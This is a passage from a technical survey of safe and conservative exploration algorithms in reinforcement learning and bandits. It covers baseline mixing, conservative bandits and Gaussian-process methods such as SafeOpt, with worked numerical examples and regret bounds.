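S-OPS avoids a long initial phase on the baseline. Stradi and colleagues designed it for costs that follow a fixed distribution and rewards that may change arbitrarily. In each episode, it finds a promising candidate policy without requiring that the candidate be safe, and then makes the episode safe by mixing in the baseline:

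1. It updates the previous candidate's occupancy measure, giving more weight to actions that earned more. It then moves the result to the nearest occupancy measure that looks feasible at the lowest plausible costs. The policy of this measure is the new candidate.
2. It computes an upper bound w on the candidate's expected cost. For every state and action, it multiplies the highest plausible cost by the highest plausible probability of a visit, then adds up the products. It caps the sum at H.
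3. If w is at most b, it plays the candidate. Otherwise, it tosses a biased coin before the episode and plays the baseline with probability

p = (w − b) / (w − β),

and the candidate with probability 1 − p. (In earlier sections, p was the probability of the risky action.) With several constraints, it uses the largest p that any of them requires.

The safety proof takes one line. As long as the confidence intervals hold, the expected cost of the mixture is at most

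pβ + (1 − p)w = w − p(w − β) = b.

The candidate's probability starts at d/(H − β), as calculated earlier, and never falls below that value, so the learner collects some data on untested actions from the start.

In the running example, suppose the candidate always plays the risky action. The table shows the mixture for three values of w.

| Upper bound w | Probability p of the baseline | Cost if the risky action cost w | True expected cost | Expected reward | Regret per episode |
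|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.443 | 0.107 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 |

The mixture is safe in every row. Regret comes only from the gap between w and the true cost of 0.7, which makes the learner play the baseline more often than necessary.

With more data, the risky action alone no longer looks feasible, so the candidate is itself a mixture. After 100 plays with an estimated cost of exactly 0.7, the optimistic planner from the first section chose the risky action with probability 0.76. The upper bound on this candidate's cost is 0.706, which gives p = 0.51. The learner then plays the risky action with probability 0.37, the same as the purely pessimistic planner. The two approaches agree here because policies over two actions differ only in how often they play the risky one. With more actions, the approaches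 can choose different policies.

As before, the guarantee covers only the expected cost before the coin toss. In an environment with several steps, the learner can't replace the toss with a single policy that randomises at each step and has the same occupancy measure, because calculating that policy requires the true transition probabilities.

#### Why regret grows as 1/d

Stradi and colleagues originally proved regret of order √K/d² for margins below 1. Zuo and Stradi reduce this to √K/d for the same algorithm. Rearranging the mixing rule gives

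p(b − β) = (1 − p)(w − b).

With w = 1 in the example, both sides are 0.143. Playing the baseline instead of the candidate changes an episode's reward by at most H, and b − β is at least d. The total regret from using the baseline is therefore at most H/d times the sum of (1 − p)(w − b) over all episodes.

The excess w − b is entirely estimation error, because the candidate met the limit under optimistic cost estimates. The factor 1 − p is the probability that the learner plays the candidate and collects data that reduce this error. Their product is at most about the sum of the confidence radii expected in the episode. These sums add up to order √K across episodes, by the counting argument from the first section.

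The original proof summed w − b without the factor 1 − p. It allowed for the candidate being played with probability as low as d/H in every episode, which introduced another factor of H/d. With H = 1 and d = 0.05, the new analysis reduces the multiplier of √K from 400 to 20.

In full, the new bound is of order H³S√(AK)/d + H⁴S³A/d. The growing term matches DOPE's, although S-OPS also allows for changing rewards.

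### Searching for a better baseline

A small d slows S-OPS down even if much safer policies exist. MA-OPS (Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search), also by Zuo and Stradi, spends its first episodes looking for such a policy. It ignores rewards during this search:

1. Using optimistic costs and transitions, it finds the policy with the largest apparent margin. Call this margin ρ_high. It is at least ρ as long as the confidence intervals hold.
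2. If d is at least ρ_high/2, it keeps the original baseline and ends the search.
3. Otherwise, it computes a pessimistic bound w on the new policy's cost. The policy's margin is then at least ρ_low = b − w. If ρ_low is at least ρ_high/2, the policy becomes the new baseline, with w as its cost bound, and the search ends.
4. If neither test succeeds, it mixes the new policy with the original baseline by the same rule as S-OPS. It repeats this mixture until the coin selects the new policy, then updates its estimates and returns to step 1.

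Either way, the search ends with a baseline whose known margin is at least ρ/2. MA-OPS then runs S-OPS with this baseline for the remaining episodes. The learner never needs to know ρ.

Suppose the learner knows only that the cautious action costs at most 0.45, so d = 0.05. It can also do nothing, which has zero reward and cost, but it doesn't know this. The Slater margin is then 0.5. If the learner tries doing nothing from the start of the search and always observes a cost of zero, ρ_high is 0.5 plus the confidence radius and ρ_low is 0.5 minus it. The search ends once the radius is at most 1/6, which takes 67 plays with the 95% intervals from the first section. Early on, the learner must also play the cautious action to stay safe, so the expected length of the search is about 109 episodes.

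The new baseline earns no reward, but its cost bound is only 0.17, so S-OPS can initially play the untested risky action with probability 0.40, compared with 0.09 under the original baseline. If the only problem is that the original baseline's cost bound is loose, the learner can instead keep that baseline and tighten the bound by playing it alone for a while.

#### Why the search is short

The proof compares ρ_high and ρ_low, whose difference consists only of estimation errors. Let C = H²S√A, and leave out logarithms and numerical constants.

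- While the search continues, ρ_low is below ρ_high/2, so their difference is more than ρ/2.
- Over n plays of newly found policies, the differences add up to at most C√n, by the usual counting argument. Hence nρ/2 ≤ C√n, so n is at most of order C²/ρ² and the differences add up to at most order C²/ρ.
- Before each of these plays, the learner plays the original baseline p/(1 − p) times on average. By the mixing rule, this is at most (w − b)/d, or 0 if w is below b. Since w − b = −ρ_low, it is also at most the difference between ρ_high and ρ_low, divided by d.
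- The baseline episodes therefore add up to order C²/(dρ). Since d is at most ρ, this also covers the C²/ρ² plays of new policies.

The whole search takes at most order H⁴S²A/(dρ) episodes, which is the length of DOPE's baseline phase with one factor d replaced by ρ. Each search episode loses at most H in reward. Afterwards, S-OPS has a margin of at least ρ/2, so its regret is of order √K/ρ. Showing only the margins and K, the total is

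√K/ρ + 1/(dρ).

The original margin now affects only a term that doesn't grow with K. Zuo and Stradi also prove a matching lower bound, which a later section covers.

The search gives MA-OPS a smaller regret bound than S-OPS only in long runs, because the MA-OPS bound has a larger constant term. In the ten-state environment with d = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the MA-OPS bound becomes smaller after about 500 million episodes, ignoring logarithms and numerical constants. Neither bound falls below HK, the largest possible regret, until after about 550 million episodes. In this environment, MA-OPS therefore has the better guarantee whenever either bound is informative.

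### When no safe policy is known

A learner without a safe policy can first search for one, with a total violation that doesn't grow with K. In the earlier example with two possible worlds, one action has a cost of 0.3 and the other 0.8, and the learner doesn't know which is which. Playing each action half the time has an expected cost of 0.55. With 95% intervals and typical data, about 94 such episodes are enough to show that the cheaper action is safe. The total positive violation is then 4.7, however long the run continues.

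CV-OPS (Constant Violation Optimistic Policy Search), by Stradi and colleagues, does this for CMDPs with several constraints. It runs two learning algorithms against each other. One chooses policies to minimise a weighted sum of the constraint violations, and the other shifts weight towards the constraint that the policies violate most. With a single constraint, there are no weights to adjust, so only the first algorithm is needed.

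The search ends when the policies' total observed margin below the limits clearly exceeds what the two algorithms' regret bounds and random noise could explain. CV-OPS then defines the new baseline as a random draw from all the policies played so far. It estimates this baseline's margin as the average observed margin minus an allowance for noise. With high probability, the estimate is at least ρ/2 and no larger than the true margin, so CV-OPS can safely switch to S-OPS.

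The search must end because the policy learner eventually does almost as well as the safest policy. After t episodes, the total margin is at least ρt minus an error of order √(t ln t), and the stopping threshold also grows as √(t ln t). The margin therefore passes the threshold after on the order of 1/ρ² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Stradi and colleagues give a bound of 1/ρ⁴, but note that it would be 1/ρ² if the policy learner's regret bound had no logarithmic factor. At ρ = 0.2, that would reduce the factor from 625 to 25.

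With high probability, all violations occur during the search, so a user can supervise that phase more closely. FlexDOME, by Zuo and colleagues, has a similar violation guarantee and needs less computation per episode, but its regret is of order K^(5/6) instead of √K.

### Regret by margin

The table shows how each regret bound depends on K, d and ρ, omitting logarithms and the factors S, A and H. The numbers are for K = 10,000, d = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, as in the example with the do-nothing action. Every algorithm except CV-OPS has zero violation.

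| Algorithm | Rewards | Regret | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | Fixed distribution | √K/d + 1/min{d, d²} | 2,400 |
| DOPE | Fixed distribution | √K/d + 1/d² | 2,400 |
| DOPE+ | Fixed distribution | √K/d + 1/d² | 2,400 |
| S-OPS, original analysis | May change | √K/min{d, d²} | 40,000 |
| S-OPS, new analysis | May change | √K/d | 2,000 |
| MA-OPS | May change | √K/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 240 |
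| CV-OPS, violation of order 1/ρ⁴ | May change | √K/min{ρ, ρ²} + 1/ρ⁴ | 416 |

For DOPE, the second term is the regret from its initial baseline phase. The CV-OPS entry uses the original analysis of S-OPS. With the new analysis, its growing term should fall to √K/ρ, which would make its value 216, slightly below that of MA-OPS, because CV-OPS doesn't have to mix a baseline into its search.

The advantage of MA-OPS depends on the gap between d and ρ. If the baseline's known margin is at least half the Slater margin, the search can improve the growing term by at most a factor of about two. In that case, DOPE+ has the better growing term for long episodes with fixed reward distributions, because its term grows as H^2.5 while the MA-OPS term grows as H³.

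## Keeping reward close to a baseline policy

The baseline policies in the previous section kept a separate cost below a limit. Many operators worry about the reward itself, because they have a system that works reasonably well and a learner that experiments with it might earn much less for a while. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a company that wants to try new content on its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point.

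They turn this into a constraint on a bandit. Let r₀ be the baseline action's mean reward, and let α now stand for the fraction of it that the operator is willing to lose. With high probability, the learner must satisfy

r(a_1) + … + r(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) · r₀ · t for every t = 1, …, K,

where r(a_j) is the mean reward of the action played in episode j.

### A budget for exploration

The learner's exploration budget is the left side minus the right. Every baseline episode adds αr₀ to it, and any action that earns less than (1 − α)r₀ reduces it. With r₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a thousand baseline episodes build a budget of 50. The learner could then go 111 episodes in a row without earning any reward.

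A cost limit on every episode doesn't let surplus from earlier episodes offset a later shortfall. The conservative constraint does, which makes it closer to a limit on signed violation. If the "cost" of an episode is its signed shortfall below (1 − α)r₀, the running sum must never be positive. The constraint therefore suits revenue, where earlier gains can make up for later losses, better than it suits injuries.

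Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, does the following in each episode:

1. It computes a confidence interval for the mean reward of every action. If it knows r₀, the baseline's interval is just that number.
2. It finds the action with the highest upper end, as UCB1 does.
3. It adds up the lower ends for all past plays and for the play it is considering.
4. If this pessimistic total is at least (1 − α)r₀t, it plays the action. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

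Suppose again that r₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, and that the one untested action might earn 0. If the learner tries it after m baseline episodes, its pessimistic total reward is 0.5m, which must be at least 0.45(m + 1). The learner therefore needs nine baseline episodes before its first experiment.

One play of the new action gives the learner very little information, so the lower end of the interval stays at 0 and the learner needs another nine baseline plays before the second experiment. The table continues the example with the 95% intervals from the first section, assuming the new action's observed average is always 0.6.

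| Past plays of the new action | Lower end of its interval | Total baseline episodes needed before the next play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 18 |
| 5 | 0 | 54 |
| 18 | 0.28 | 65 |
| 40 | 0.39 | 54 |
| 82 | 0.45 | 0 |

The learner never has to play the baseline more than 65 times, however long the run continues. Each play earns 0.1 less than the new action would, so 65 plays reduce total reward by 6.5.

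If the new action were worse than the baseline, with an average of 0.3, the learner would play it 47 times before ruling it out and would need about 330 baseline episodes to offset those plays. Those baseline episodes would cause no regret, because the baseline would be the best action.

### Why the price is a fixed amount

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, explain the peak with a quadratic function. Let Δ₀ be the baseline's gap, meaning the reward it loses per episode compared with the best policy. Suppose the learner's regret and estimation errors over n exploratory episodes add up to at most C√n. The best policy earns αr₀ + Δ₀ more per episode than the constraint requires, so the shortfall that the budget must cover is at most

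C√n − (αr₀ + Δ₀)n.

This is a quadratic in √n, and its largest value is C²/(4(αr₀ + Δ₀)). Each baseline episode contributes αr₀ and costs Δ₀ in regret. Dividing by the first and multiplying by the second gives a total regret of order

C√K + C²Δ₀ / (αr₀(αr₀ + Δ₀)),

apart from logarithms. In the example, C is 1.36 and the formula gives 61 baseline episodes. The table has a few more because the learner must also cover the play it is about to make.

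The best policy, π*, satisfies the baseline constraint with room to spare, so the learner only needs estimates accurate enough to confirm that its preferred policy satisfies the constraint. Under a cost limit, π* may lie exactly on the limit, and then any remaining estimation error continues to reduce reward.

Wu and colleagues had already proved a bound with an added term, of order √(AK) + A/(αr₀). They compared it with a simpler method, BudgetFirst, which plays only the baseline until it has saved enough reward to cover UCB's worst-case regret for the whole run. BudgetFirst's bound is √(AK)/(αr₀), so the penalty multiplies √(AK) instead of adding to it. With five actions, K = 10,000 and αr₀ = 0.05, the bounds are 324 and about 4,500, ignoring constants and logarithms. BudgetFirst's bound is larger because of how much it saves. Yang and colleagues show that a learner that knows Δ₀ can do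 all its saving at the start and still achieve their bound, provided it saves for the peak of the quadratic and not for K episodes of regret.

The added term is unavoidable in the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm satisfying the constraint has, in some environment, regret of at least a constant times the larger of √(AK) and A/(αr₀). This remains true if the constraint applies only to the final total. Yang and colleagues point out that the result requires a poor baseline, with Δ₀ at least nine times αr₀. Their own lower bound does not need this condition, and it matches their upper bound up to logarithms. The added term is smaller when the baseline is better. With αr₀ = 0.05, it is 13A for a baseline that is 0.1 below the best action and 3.3A for one that is 0.01 below.

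Not knowing r₀ makes little difference. The learner estimates it from its own plays, and one constant in Wu and colleagues' bound rises from 6 to 7. The bound grows more when rewards change arbitrarily. The added term is then of order A/(αr₀)², which is 20 times as large at αr₀ = 0.05, and Wu and colleagues left open whether the increase is necessary.

### Linear rewards, and where the excess caution comes from

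On a website, the best content and the baseline's reward both depend on the visitor. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) models this with rewards that are linear in an action's D features, which can change from round to round. The learner keeps a confidence set for the unknown weights and finds the action with the highest reward under any weights in the set. It plays that action only if the constraint would hold under the single weight vector in the set that gives the lowest total reward for the new action and all past exploratory actions.

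The proof limits the number of baseline rounds to order D²/(αr₀(αr₀ + Δ₀)), independent of K, where r₀ and Δ₀ are now the lowest values over all rounds. The printed theorem omits the factor αr₀, which appears in the last line of its proof. The constant is 114, so for D = 4, αr₀ = 0.05 and Δ₀ = 0.1 the limit is above 240,000 rounds even without the logarithms and noise terms. The algorithm does far better than this limit in simulation. With 100 actions, four features and the tenth-best action as the baseline, its regret per round approached that of the unconstrained algorithm within 40,000 rounds. It never broke the constraint, whereas the unconstrained algorithm often did in the first 1,000 rounds.

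Even so, these algorithms play the baseline much more than they need to. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) show this in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* with an "oracle" version of Conservative UCB, which checks the constraint using the true mean rewards. Its regret was almost the same as that of unconstrained UCB, so nearly all of the regret that Conservative UCB added in their test came from how it checks the constraint.

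One cause is that the test adds up a separate worst case for every action. Suppose the learner has played ten actions 100 times each. With 95% intervals, the test subtracts 13.6 for each action, or 136 in total. But all ten averages are very unlikely to be too high at once, and the sum of 1,000 rewards is typically within about 43 of its mean. Garcelon and colleagues therefore start from the rewards received and subtract one allowance for noise. At αr₀ = 0.05, it would take almost 1,900 baseline episodes to make up the difference of 93.

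The other cause is that the learner chooses only between the most optimistic action and the baseline. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and the most optimistic action has an interval from 0.1 to 0.9. That action could earn 0.35 less than the required 0.45, which exceeds the budget, so the learner plays the baseline. An action with an interval from 0.4 to 0.7 could fall short by only 0.05 and might also beat the baseline. Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm plays the most optimistic action among those that pass the test. Wu and colleagues had suggested falling back on the action with the highest lower end, which rebuilds the budget faster but may give the learner little information.

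The experiments used 70 random bandit problems with ten actions each, α = 0.05 and a million rounds. On the problem where the full method helped least, the new test alone reduced regret by 43%, the new choice of action alone by 12%, and both together by more than 51%. In a linear problem with 100 features, the choice of action accounted for most of the improvement, a reduction of 38%. On a dataset of joke ratings, where the algorithm had to learn a new user's tastes and α was 0.01, regret was less than half that of Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm. The theorem's regret bound is of the same order as before, so it does not reflect these improvements.

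### Looser and stricter versions

A manager is more likely to check revenue every week than after every visitor. If the constraint applies only at checkpoints, the learner can make up for early losses by playing the baseline before the next checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 100 rounds and the same r₀ and α as before, it could start with ten plays that earn nothing, because 90 baseline rounds would bring the total to the required 45. Garcelon and colleagues prove that the extra regret from caution disappears from the bound once the checkpoints are far enough apart. If a checkpoint can come at any time, the learner again has to be cautious in every round.

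A start-up with debt payments, by contrast, needs the money it actually receives to stay above the bar, and even a small probability of failure may be too much. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) guarantees this with certainty. Its learner adds up the rewards it has received, assumes that the next one will be 0, and experiments only if the total would still meet the bar. The first experiment again needs nine baseline rounds. The learner can then experiment again at once if the result was 1, but must wait nine more rounds if it was 0. The added regret doesn't grow with K. The guarantee requires the baseline's reward to be a known constant, or at least to lie in a known range above zero, so it suits a baseline like a bank deposit better than one like an existing website.

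With a fixed percentage, the permitted loss also grows in proportion to the length of the run. At r₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, it is 500 after 10,000 rounds. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead limits the total expected loss relative to the baseline to an amount that grows only logarithmically. Its baseline is a random mixture that covers every action, so playing it also produces data on the alternatives. In the earlier examples, baseline episodes taught the learner nothing about untested actions.

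In recent simulations, caution increased regret by widely varying amounts. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies learners that present two items and observe only which one a user prefers. One cautious algorithm had 1.39 times the regret of its unconstrained counterpart, and another had 2.69 times the regret of its counterpart. In the second comparison, the unconstrained algorithm was below the required level on average for about the first 190 rounds. Always playing the baseline was safe but had two to four times the regret of the cautious algorithms.

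### From single actions to whole policies

"Never much worse than the baseline" is harder to define with several steps. One could require that, at every step, the rewards received so far be at least (1 − α) times those the baseline would have received. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that no learner can guarantee this, because even the optimal policy can be unlucky. If the optimal policy earns 1 with probability 0.6 at the first step and the baseline independently earns 1 with probability 0.5, there is a 20% chance that the optimal policy gets nothing and the baseline gets 1. Allowing for bad luck would require a slack of order √t, which loosens the condition as t grows.

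Garcelon and colleagues compare expected total rewards from the same starting state, one total for the sequence of policies the learner played and one for the baseline. Comparing long-run averages doesn't work, since a policy's average may be a poor guide to what it earns in the next hundred steps. In a process that never resets, returning to the baseline may also fail to rebuild the budget at first. For example, a shop that has run down its stock keeps losing sales for a while after it goes back to its old ordering rule.

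Their algorithm for such continuing problems has regret of order √T over T steps, but the number of baseline steps can also grow as √T instead of staying constant. It requires an environment in which every policy keeps returning to every state. They tested it on an inventory problem where the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. Their algorithm met the constraint throughout, while the unconstrained algorithm often broke it early on, especially for small α.

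Episodes remove most of these difficulties, because every policy starts afresh. The constraint becomes

V_r(π_1) + … + V_r(π_k) ≥ (1 − α) · k · V_r(π₀) for every k = 1, …, K,

where π₀ is the baseline policy. This has the same form as in a bandit, so Yang and colleagues can apply their quadratic argument to any learner with regret of order C√K. For an MDP with a finite number of states, C² is H³SA. They also prove a matching lower bound by running the argument backwards. If a learner rarely plays the baseline, its other episodes form an unconstrained learner, which must have regret of order C√n in some environment, and the few baseline episodes can't cover the resulting shortfall.

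Suppose that in the ten-state environment with A = 5 and H = 10, the baseline earns 5 per episode, the best policy earns 6, and α = 0.1. The added term is about 67,000, while the growing term is about 224,000 after a million episodes and 2.2 million after 100 million episodes. In Garcelon and colleagues' earlier bound for the episodic setting, the added term was larger by a factor of H²S, which is 1,000 here.

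### When every episode must reach the threshold

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires V_r(π_k) ≥ γ in every episode k, where γ is below the baseline's reward by a tolerance κ. High reward in earlier episodes cannot offset a shortfall in a later one, so a robot that walks well for 99 episodes is still not allowed to fall in the next. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) imposes the same kind of limit on each round of a linear bandit.

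Li and colleagues' algorithm, StepMix, limits the risk by changing only part of an episode. It computes an optimistic policy and forms H + 1 candidates, which follow the baseline for the first 0, 1, …, H steps and the optimistic policy after that. Among the candidates whose pessimistic reward is at least γ, it then finds the one with the fewest baseline steps. Suppose H = 3 and γ = 2.1, and the pessimistic rewards with 0, 1, 2 and 3 baseline steps are 1.2, 1.9, 2.3 and 2.5. StepMix finds the candidate with two baseline steps. This candidate differs from the one with one baseline step only at step 2, so StepMix follows each of them with equal probability at that step, which brings the pessimistic reward down to exactly 2.1. If no candidate reaches γ, StepMix follows the baseline. A variant called EpsMix chooses at random between the baseline and the optimistic policy before the episode, much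 as S-OPS does.

This is a special case of zero violation of a cost limit. If each step costs 1 minus its reward, the limit is H − γ and the baseline margin d equals κ, so OptPess-LP and DOPE could solve the problem too. But their regret bounds multiply √K by 1/d, whereas StepMix has regret of order

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ₀(1/κ² + S/κ).

In the ten-state environment with κ = Δ₀ = 1, this is about 8 million after a billion episodes, compared with 710 million for the growing term in DOPE's bound and 220 million for the one in DOPE+'s. StepMix can do better because policies with higher reward are also safer here. The best policy's reward exceeds the threshold by κ + Δ₀, so after a limited number of episodes the optimistic policy passes the test unaltered.

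Li and colleagues compared the algorithms in a small random environment with four states, two actions and three steps. DOPE was the first to depart from the baseline policy, but it explored less efficiently and ended with much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix. OptPess-LP never departed from the baseline. They also show that an operator who has old records but no baseline policy can first learn one from those records. Their theorem requires on the order of H⁵SA/κ² recorded episodes, where κ is now half the margin of the policy that produced the records. This expression equals 5 million for the ten-state environment at κ = 1, although 5,000 to 8,000 episodes were enough in their tests with five states and three steps.

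## Extending a known safe set with Gaussian processes

In some problems, a single bad trial can cause damage, so every choice the learner tries must be safe by itself. A drone with unstable controller settings crashes even if the learner had a low probability of choosing them. In linear bandits with a limit on each action, the assumption that costs are linear makes safe learning possible. The weaker assumption that similar choices have similar costs can also be enough.

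### Certifying the next interval

In the dose example, a dose x between 0 and 1 has cost 0.3 + 0.4x, and the limit is 0.5. Suppose the learner doesn't know this formula, only that a dose of 0 is safe and that L = 0.5 is a Lipschitz constant, meaning that the costs of two doses differ by at most 0.5 times the distance between them. If it measures a cost of 0.3 at dose 0, then any dose x has a cost of at most 0.3 + 0.5x, so all doses up to 0.4 are safe. A trial at 0.4, where the cost is 0.46, extends the known safe range to 0.48, and a trial at 0.48 extends it to 0.496. Each trial extends the range by four fifths of the remaining distance to 0.5, the highest dose that is actually safe.

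With L = 2 the learner would also stay safe, but would need 22 trials instead of three to get equally close. With L = 0.2, which is less than the true slope, the learner would wrongly conclude from the first measurement that every dose is safe, including a dose of 1, which has a cost of 0.7.

Noise makes the learner stop earlier. If its upper bound on each cost is 0.02 too high, the safe range approaches 0.45 instead of 0.5. Even this precision takes about 4,600 plays per dose with 95% intervals and the noise in the running example.

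A safe region can also be cut off from the starting point. For example, a machine might vibrate dangerously at medium speeds but run smoothly, and most productively, at high speeds. A learner that starts at a low speed can extend its range only to the edge of the dangerous band. Certifying a high speed from there would also certify every speed in between, including the dangerous ones, which cannot happen if the Lipschitz constant is correct.

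Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, therefore compare a learner with the best choice it could safely reach. Let f(x) be a value that must be at least h. (A cost limit has this form if f is minus the cost and h is −b.) Starting from a seed set of safe choices, they add every x′ for which some x already in the set satisfies

f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

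where d is distance and ε is the precision with which the learner can measure f. They repeat this until nothing more can be added. No algorithm with this precision and no other knowledge can certify a choice outside the resulting reachable set, so none can promise to find the global optimum.

### Gaussian processes

The Lipschitz argument uses one measurement at a time, whereas a Gaussian process combines them all. It is a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two points. It usually shrinks with distance, which expresses the assumption that nearby choices behave alike. If the mean is 0 before any data arrive, then after t measurements y_t with noise variance σ², the mean and variance at x are

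μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ y_t and σ_t²(x) = k(x,x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + σ²I)⁻¹ k_t(x),

where K_t contains the covariances between the measured points and k_t(x) their covariances with x. For one exact measurement y at x₁ and an initial variance of 1, these reduce to k(x,x₁) · y and 1 − k(x,x₁)². If the covariance with a nearby point is 0.88, the measurement lowers the standard deviation there from 1 to 0.47. At a more distant point with a covariance of 0.14, it lowers it only to 0.99.

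### SafeOpt step by step

SafeOpt, the algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced, looks for the highest value of f among finitely many choices without trying any whose value is below h. For example, f could be a patient's muscle response to different patterns of spinal stimulation. In trial t, the algorithm does the following:

1. For every choice, it computes the interval μ_(t−1)(x) ± √β_t · σ_(t−1)(x) and intersects it with all earlier intervals. Call the lower end l_t(x) and the upper end u_t(x).
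2. It certifies every x′ for which some x in the previous safe set satisfies l_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. Among the certified choices, it finds the possible expanders. These are the choices where a result as high as u_t(x) would certify something new.
4. It also finds the possible maximisers, whose upper ends are at least as high as the best lower end in the safe set.
5. It tries the expander or maximiser with the widest interval, then updates the Gaussian process.

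Step 3 is necessary because reaching a better region may require trying poor choices first. Sui and colleagues also tested a simpler method that always tries the certified choice whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. It sometimes neglected low-value choices at the edge of the safe set and got stuck at a local optimum.

SafeOpt's theorem assumes a safe seed, a known Lipschitz constant, and zero-mean noise with a known bound. It also requires a known bound B on the squared norm of f in the function space that belongs to the kernel (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS). The norm measures how complicated f is by the kernel's standard. The theorem sets

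β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ),

where γ_t is the most information that t measurements can give about f. With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is then safe, and after t* trials the certified choice with the highest lower end is within ε of the best reachable one. Here t* is the smallest t for which t/(β_t γ_t) is at least C(R + 1)/ε², where R is the number of reachable choices and C depends on the noise. This guarantee limits the number of trials, not the regret.

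The constants are too large for practical use. At trial 30 with δ = 0.05, the interval extends at least 280 standard deviations to each side, even if γ_t is only 1. With 50 reachable choices, ε = 0.1 and a noise level of 0.1, t* is at least 57 billion.

SafeOpt can also work without a Lipschitz constant, by certifying a choice as safe when the lower end of its confidence interval is at least h. For methods of this kind, *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the reachable set using only the Gaussian process.

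### Thirty flights with a drone

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used this version to tune a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor drone. The algorithm chose two controller gains, which determine how the drone reacts to its position error and its speed, from 10,000 combinations. Some of these would certainly cause a crash. In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one metre, and quicker, smoother movements scored higher. The starting gains, −0.4 and −0.4, were stable but performed poorly. The safety threshold had to be below their score, because otherwise the algorithm could not have certified any neighbouring gains.

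After 30 flights the algorithm had found gains that gave a fast, smooth response, and no flight had scored below the threshold. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have started where it was most uncertain, with both gains at 0.1, and these gains make the drone unstable.

The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because Berkenkamp and colleagues used intervals of two standard deviations. The result is also weak statistical evidence of safety. Even if the flights were independent, 30 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure probability of up to 9.5% per flight, at 95% confidence.

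### When the constants are guesses

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of used a fixed interval width chosen by rule of thumb, such as two, three or four standard deviations, instead of a valid bound. They tested the consequences on 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10, running each algorithm 10,000 times per function for 20 trials. When they used a valid bound, they chose a newer one, much tighter than the bound in the original theorem, and set δ = 0.01.

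| Basis for safety | Runs that couldn't start exploring | Runs with an unsafe trial | Unsafe runs on the worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% |
| Norm guessed as 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% |
| Correct norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Norm guessed as 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Slope and noise bounds only | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |

The theorem's failure probability applies to each function separately, so the last column is the relevant one. With the norm set too low, the worst function had unsafe runs 13 times as often as δ allows. A very high norm would be safer, but in the test, even doubling the correct value prevented exploration in most runs. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found no way to derive a numerical bound from what an engineer typically knows.

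Their alternative, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), is the last row of the table. It still uses the Gaussian process to decide what to try, but certifies a choice x′ only if a measurement y at some x satisfies

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible noise. If L and E are correct, every trial is safe with certainty. LoSBO has no theorem about how much of the safe set it explores, though it performed best in these tests.

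A bound on the slope is easier to interpret than an RKHS norm, but the user still has to know it. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which a real user couldn't do. Estimating L from data requires trials that must already be safe. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) says that the worst-case Lipschitz constant is typically so large that the safe set can't expand.

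LoSBO also needs the noise to be small. In the running example, a dose with a mean cost of 0.3 can return a cost of 1, so E is at least 0.7. Any measured cost plus 0.7 exceeds the limit of 0.5, so the learner can never certify a second dose. The method suits sensor readings with a small, known error much better than binary outcomes such as whether a patient is harmed.

### Safe states must also permit return

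SafeOpt can next try any choice it has certified as safe, but a rover can only drive to a neighbouring place. If it drives into a crater with walls too steep to climb, it is stuck, even if every place it has visited was safe. Episodic learners avoid this problem because they start over every H steps.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extend SafeOpt to such environments with an algorithm called SafeMDP. A new state must meet three conditions:

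- Its safety value is at least h, according to the Lipschitz argument.
- The learner can reach it in one step from the current safe set.
- From there, the learner can get back to that set through certified states only.

SafeMDP picks the most uncertain state that might enlarge the safe set and travels there by the shortest certified path. Under assumptions like SafeOpt's, with probability at least 1 − δ, it visits no unsafe state and, after finitely many measurements, certifies every state that is reachable with precision ε. Unlike SVAE, SafeMDP can check for dead ends in advance, because it is given the state that each action leads to.

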